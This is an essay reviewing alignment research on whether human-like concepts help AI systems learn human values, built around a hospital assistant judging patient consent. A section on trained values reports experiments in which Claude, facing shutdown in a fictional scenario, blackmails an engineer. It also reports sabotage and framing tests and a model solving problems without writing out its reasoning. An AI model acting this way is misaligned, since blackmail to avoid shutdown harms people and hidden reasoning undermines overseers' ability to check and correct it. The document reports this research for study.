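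Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, calculated how much a mismatch of this kind slows learning. In their model, a teacher describes a new object only by saying which of two familiar objects it is more like. The student's own arrangement of objects would give the opposite answer in a fraction ε of cases. Each answer then carries only

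C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the minimum number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C.

| Comparisons on which teacher and student disagree | Answers needed, relative to a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 8.4 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees 90% of the time does as well as one that disagrees 10% of the time, because it can learn to reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve of learning speed against similarity, with the slowest learning at intermediate similarity.

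Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. The models had to learn 100 new picture categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. The most human-like models learned best, and similarity to people predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example. The table shows how accurately models recognised familiar categories in unusual pictures.

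| Pictures | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most vision models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The theory explains the success of the most human-like models better than that of the least human-like ones. It puts the low point at 50% disagreement with people, while the experiment measured distance from the average model. Probably few vision models disagree with people on most comparisons, so reversing the answers is unlikely to explain why the least human-like models did well. All the models of one design, BEiT, had very low similarity to people and learned well, so differences in design may account for part of the curve.

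Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied morality rather than pictures. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program then chose actions and received rewards based on the moral ratings. Its representation of the actions was a fixed table of similarities taken from one of several language models. The program chose from 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds, learning from the rewards, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

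Programs with more human-like similarities earned higher rewards and chose fewer immoral actions (those rated below 50), both while learning and afterwards. Similarities between old and new actions mattered more than similarities among the old ones, as Wynn and colleagues had predicted mathematically. They then repeated the experiment with ten values, including fairness and honesty, and the pattern mostly held. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like similarities made no significant difference on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person. Human-like similarities also didn't help when the reward was the number of characters in the description, so they aren't better for every task.

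Language models differ in many ways, so it is hard to attribute differences in their performance to similarity alone. But Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted the similarities directly, and performance fell as the corruption increased. Beyond a certain point, the program would have performed better without using similarity at all. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2025 experiment provides similar evidence, since training vision models on human judgements also improved their handling of unfamiliar images.

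Wynn and colleagues used only text, so their results don't show that images help a model to learn values. Images would help if they made the similarities between moral cases more human-like, but the matched pairs of models with and without vision showed little sign of this for abstract words. Recordings could still help with details that the notes leave out.

### Small errors under a wide search

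Once the assistant has learned to recognise acceptable plans, the hospital might ask it to find one. Say it considers 10,000 ways of arranging next month's operations, of which only 100 treat every patient acceptably. Its detector passes 95% of the acceptable plans and 1% of the others. So 95 acceptable plans and 99 unacceptable ones pass, and a plan picked at random from these is slightly more likely to be unacceptable.

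The same detector would work well on ordinary consultations. If 90 of 100 patients had consented, it would clear about 86 of those 90 and, on average, only 0.1 of the 10 who had not. It does worse on the plans because so few of them are good. For 95% of the plans that pass to be good, the detector would have to pass about 0.05% of bad plans instead of 1%.

Picking the plan with the highest score can be worse than picking at random. If a flaw in the detector gives one plan in a thousand a higher score than any correctly scored plan, the chance that such a plan comes top is 1% in a search of 10 plans, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000, even though the detector is equally accurate in each search.

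Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with a device that steers events towards whatever its user asks for. The user wants his mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be far from its centre. The device could fulfil that request by blowing up the building. People rarely have to say that they don't want an explosion, because a human rescuer would never consider one.

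A second detector that uses another modality could help a lot. Suppose the first detector checks the notes and the second checks the recordings, and the second passes 95% of the good plans that the first lets through. The number of bad plans left depends on how often both detectors wrongly pass the same plan.

| Bad plans passing the first detector that also pass the second | Good plans left | Bad plans left |
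|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1 |
| 30% | 90 | 30 |
| 100% | 90 | 99 |

Notes and recordings miss some different things, but both may miss pressure the family put on the patient at home. If the search favours plans that pass both checks, it will also tend to find the cases that both miss, which was also the weakness of adding cameras to the guarded vault.

How accurate a concept has to be also depends on what the system does with it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty, and so steers the world towards endless repetition of the same "best" day. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this outcome, but they use it to show how nearly perfect values could still produce a terrible future.

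In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values can be disastrous if a very powerful system optimises the long-term future around them. He argues that instead of building such a system, developers should aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, deceive people or resist correction. Its concepts could differ from ours in many ways, provided it behaved safely in the situations it actually met. He compares this with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though some altered pictures fool them but not people.

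Carlsmith's reply applies well to the hospital example, where an assistant that stops and asks a nurse whenever consent looks doubtful can tolerate more errors than one that rearranges the whole hospital to maximise a consent score. But he admits that a system could look for the closest harmful plan that its rules don't forbid, and that people find it harder to predict how unfamiliar motives will apply to new cases. He would still consider it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

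### Understanding values and caring about them

Even a perfect detector wouldn't help if the system that chose the plans ignored it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, have expressed this worry in the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should nevertheless make them more optimistic. He separated three achievements:

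- Understanding: the system can work out what people value, though it may not tell them.
- Identification: people have a function they can query to find out how good or bad an outcome is.
- Motivation: the system tries to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, but he argued that its researchers had also treated identifying human values as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey cares about. GPT-4 could already give reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett expected that a multimodal successor would soon be able to tell whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an ordinary person, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared whether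 it was.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them harder to put into a system's preferences. He later added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* making the same point.

Others in the discussion tried to pin down the disagreement. Barnett endorsed a summary that language models make the target much simpler to specify, because a program can now include an instruction to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that an instruction to phone a random number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders objected that a person on the phone knows little about the decision, while a language model built into the system could use all the information the system has.

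Barnett seems right that a usable source of moral judgements is progress, because developers can now specify goals that they could not have written out by hand. But that source would still have to stay reliable under a wide search, and its answers might reflect what people would say rather than the model's own knowledge. His critics also have good reason to expect that a model could understand moral concepts without being motivated by them. Training tends to correct a model's false beliefs about physics because they make its predictions worse, but a model that is indifferent to patients can predict their behaviour just as well as one that cares about them.

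Human-like concepts may still make human-like motives more likely. Carlsmith points out that language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in their training, before developers try to shape their motives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them pursue it directly. Having a concept doesn't ensure that a system will care about it, but developers can't make a system care about something it can't represent.

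Images and sound mainly help the system with identification, since they let people ask about situations that are hard to describe. They don't give it a reason to act on the answer.

### How far trained values carry over

Experiments on Claude, Anthropic's model, show that a model can recognise an act as wrong and still do it. In one fictional scenario, the model discovers that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. A model that used this against him wrote that doing so "could be considered blackmail", then argued that the stakes justified it.

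In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would change this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after different kinds of further training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
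|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| A similar set in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour did little unless they included good reasons. Examples of advice were even more efficient, although they came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

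Training on dilemmas like those in the test also improved behaviour less in other situations. The model trained on advice did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas that imitated the test, almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a hospital that trained its assistant only on hesitant patients like Beth could get a perfect score on such patients but little improvement elsewhere.

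What a model learned earlier affects how it generalises from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained two models on different documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then trained both on the same examples of how to behave. The models adopted different values, because the examples fitted more than one set of values and the earlier documents influenced which set each model learned.

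Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, is less encouraging about training in general. His *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with smaller, older models and a limited set of tests, and don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating.

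It may also be getting harder to check which concept a model uses to make a choice. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such an assistant could clear a patient for a reason that never appears in its explanation, so researchers would have to look for the reason in the assistant's internal states.

One finding by Kutasov and colleagues suggests how images and sound could help, although their experiments involved neither. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers think this is largely why the model failed when it had tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the chats reduced misbehaviour slightly but significantly, even though the model never needed to use the tools. Safety training that included pictures and recordings might similarly lead a model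 to apply its values in more kinds of situation. That benefit would come from more varied training, and the model's concept of harm might not change at all.

### Whose concept of consent?

A model can match people's average concept without matching any one person's. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge how similar various animals were to one another and what features they had, and did the same for politicians. They grouped people whose judgements were alike, then estimated how many groups they had missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate unseen species. They concluded that people hold at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings for even common nouns. Smaller samples of people show fewer meanings because they miss the rarer ones.

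If people differ this much about animals, they probably differ at least as much about consent. Suppose ten nurses rate how far a patient consented after mild pressure from her family. Five say 90 out of 100 and five say 10. A model trained on the average would learn 50, which no nurse believes. The hospital can still use the average as a reason to ask someone, but it would be wrong to call it the nurses' concept. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge the same problem with their measure, which compared models with the combined judgements of many people.

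People also disagree about how harmful images are. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 630 people, drawn equally from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, rate about 1,000 computer-generated images. The groups differed significantly in how severe they judged the harm to be, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The ratings also differed substantially from those of experts trained to apply a safety policy. A model that matched the experts would have learned the policy's definition of "harmful", which may differ from that of the people who see the images.

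The differences between groups did not match those that earlier studies had found for text. Developers therefore can't assume that people will disagree about harm in pictures the same way they disagree about harm in text.

Recordings can settle some disagreements. If one nurse imagines a nagging son and another a supportive one, a video of the conversation may lead them to agree. If they watch it and still disagree about how much pressure is acceptable, more footage probably won't help. The hospital could measure how much disagreement recordings resolve by having nurses rate cases first from notes and then from recordings. It would then have to decide whose standard to apply to the remaining disagreements, and for some decisions it might reasonably use the patient's.

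### Cases that nobody has judged

Many new cases are easier to judge than they seem. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has never met the French president's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things that people value, such as their health. On his account, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about.

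Suppose a new implant sends heart readings to a patient's insurer. She has never expressed a view about such a device, but an assistant knows that she wants to keep her illness private, and she would value its disclosure at −20. If the implant raises the chance of disclosure from 10% to 60%, that effect is worth −20 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −10 to her. The assistant could predict her objection without any examples of people refusing such an implant. Images and sound would help where they improved its estimate of what the implant does.

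This method works less well when it is unclear how an existing concept applies. Suppose a patient agrees to a detailed brain scan, and years later someone uses it to run a simulation that remembers agreeing. Did the simulation consent to being run? If there are two copies and only one agrees to an experiment, may the researchers go ahead with both? Our rules about consent developed among people who can't be copied. Video would show that the copies look and sound the same, but it wouldn't settle whether either is a person or whether one can decide for the other.

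New distinctions can also come from machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the internal states of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that affected its play, did not show up in human games and could be taught to another program. Four leading grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to show how widely such teaching would work, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some concepts that a machine learned first.

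Chess players can test whether a new concept is useful by seeing whether it helps them win, but there is no agreed test for moral concepts. If the hospital's assistant found a pattern of speech that predicted later regret, the hospital's staff could learn to hear it, but they would still have to decide whether it made a patient's consent invalid. An assistant with more sensors would probably find more such patterns, including some in signals that people can't perceive.

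Philosophers have long doubted that examples can determine how a concept applies to new cases. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results for those numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, so her past sums can't show which of the two she meant.

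Alignment researchers have argued about the related question of whether a method could automatically find a human concept inside a model and extend it safely. Suppose a method learns from cases people can judge and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", but does answer "yes" in at least one case people could not judge. Its new "yes" answers must be correct, so researchers can add them to the examples and run the method again. If the method succeeds each time, the process can stop only when no cases remain for it to answer.

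That would include strange cases, such as a robotic surgeon turning a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. As with the carbon-14 diamond, people who didn't know of the difference couldn't have covered it in their examples. Whether the change matters depends on what we want for dogs and from diamonds, so the method would need information about our values, although the examples were only about plain facts. Those who make this argument suspect that no method could provide both guarantees from a limited set of examples.

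The argument is not a proof, because a process that keeps growing may never reach every case, just as one can count even numbers forever without reaching an odd one. It also assumes that, however many cases people and earlier reporters have covered, one can always find a model that contains the information needed for one more. Critics find this plausible for questions with clear answers, but limiting the argument to those questions makes the result less surprising, because it leaves out the hard cases that require a judgement of value. Both guarantees are also absolute. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing an error, fifty rounds would have about a 40% chance of at least one, so a realistic method would have good reason to stop early.

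Critics also suggest that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" and leave such cases to people. A planner could then choose only among plans whose results were clearly acceptable. This seems sensible for the hospital, and extra modalities would help the assistant notice unusual cases. For example, a chemical sensor might detect that the dog's molecules were reversed. But the assistant would still need to judge which unusual features matter. A patient who signs with her left hand is also unusual, but that is no reason to ask her again whether she consents.
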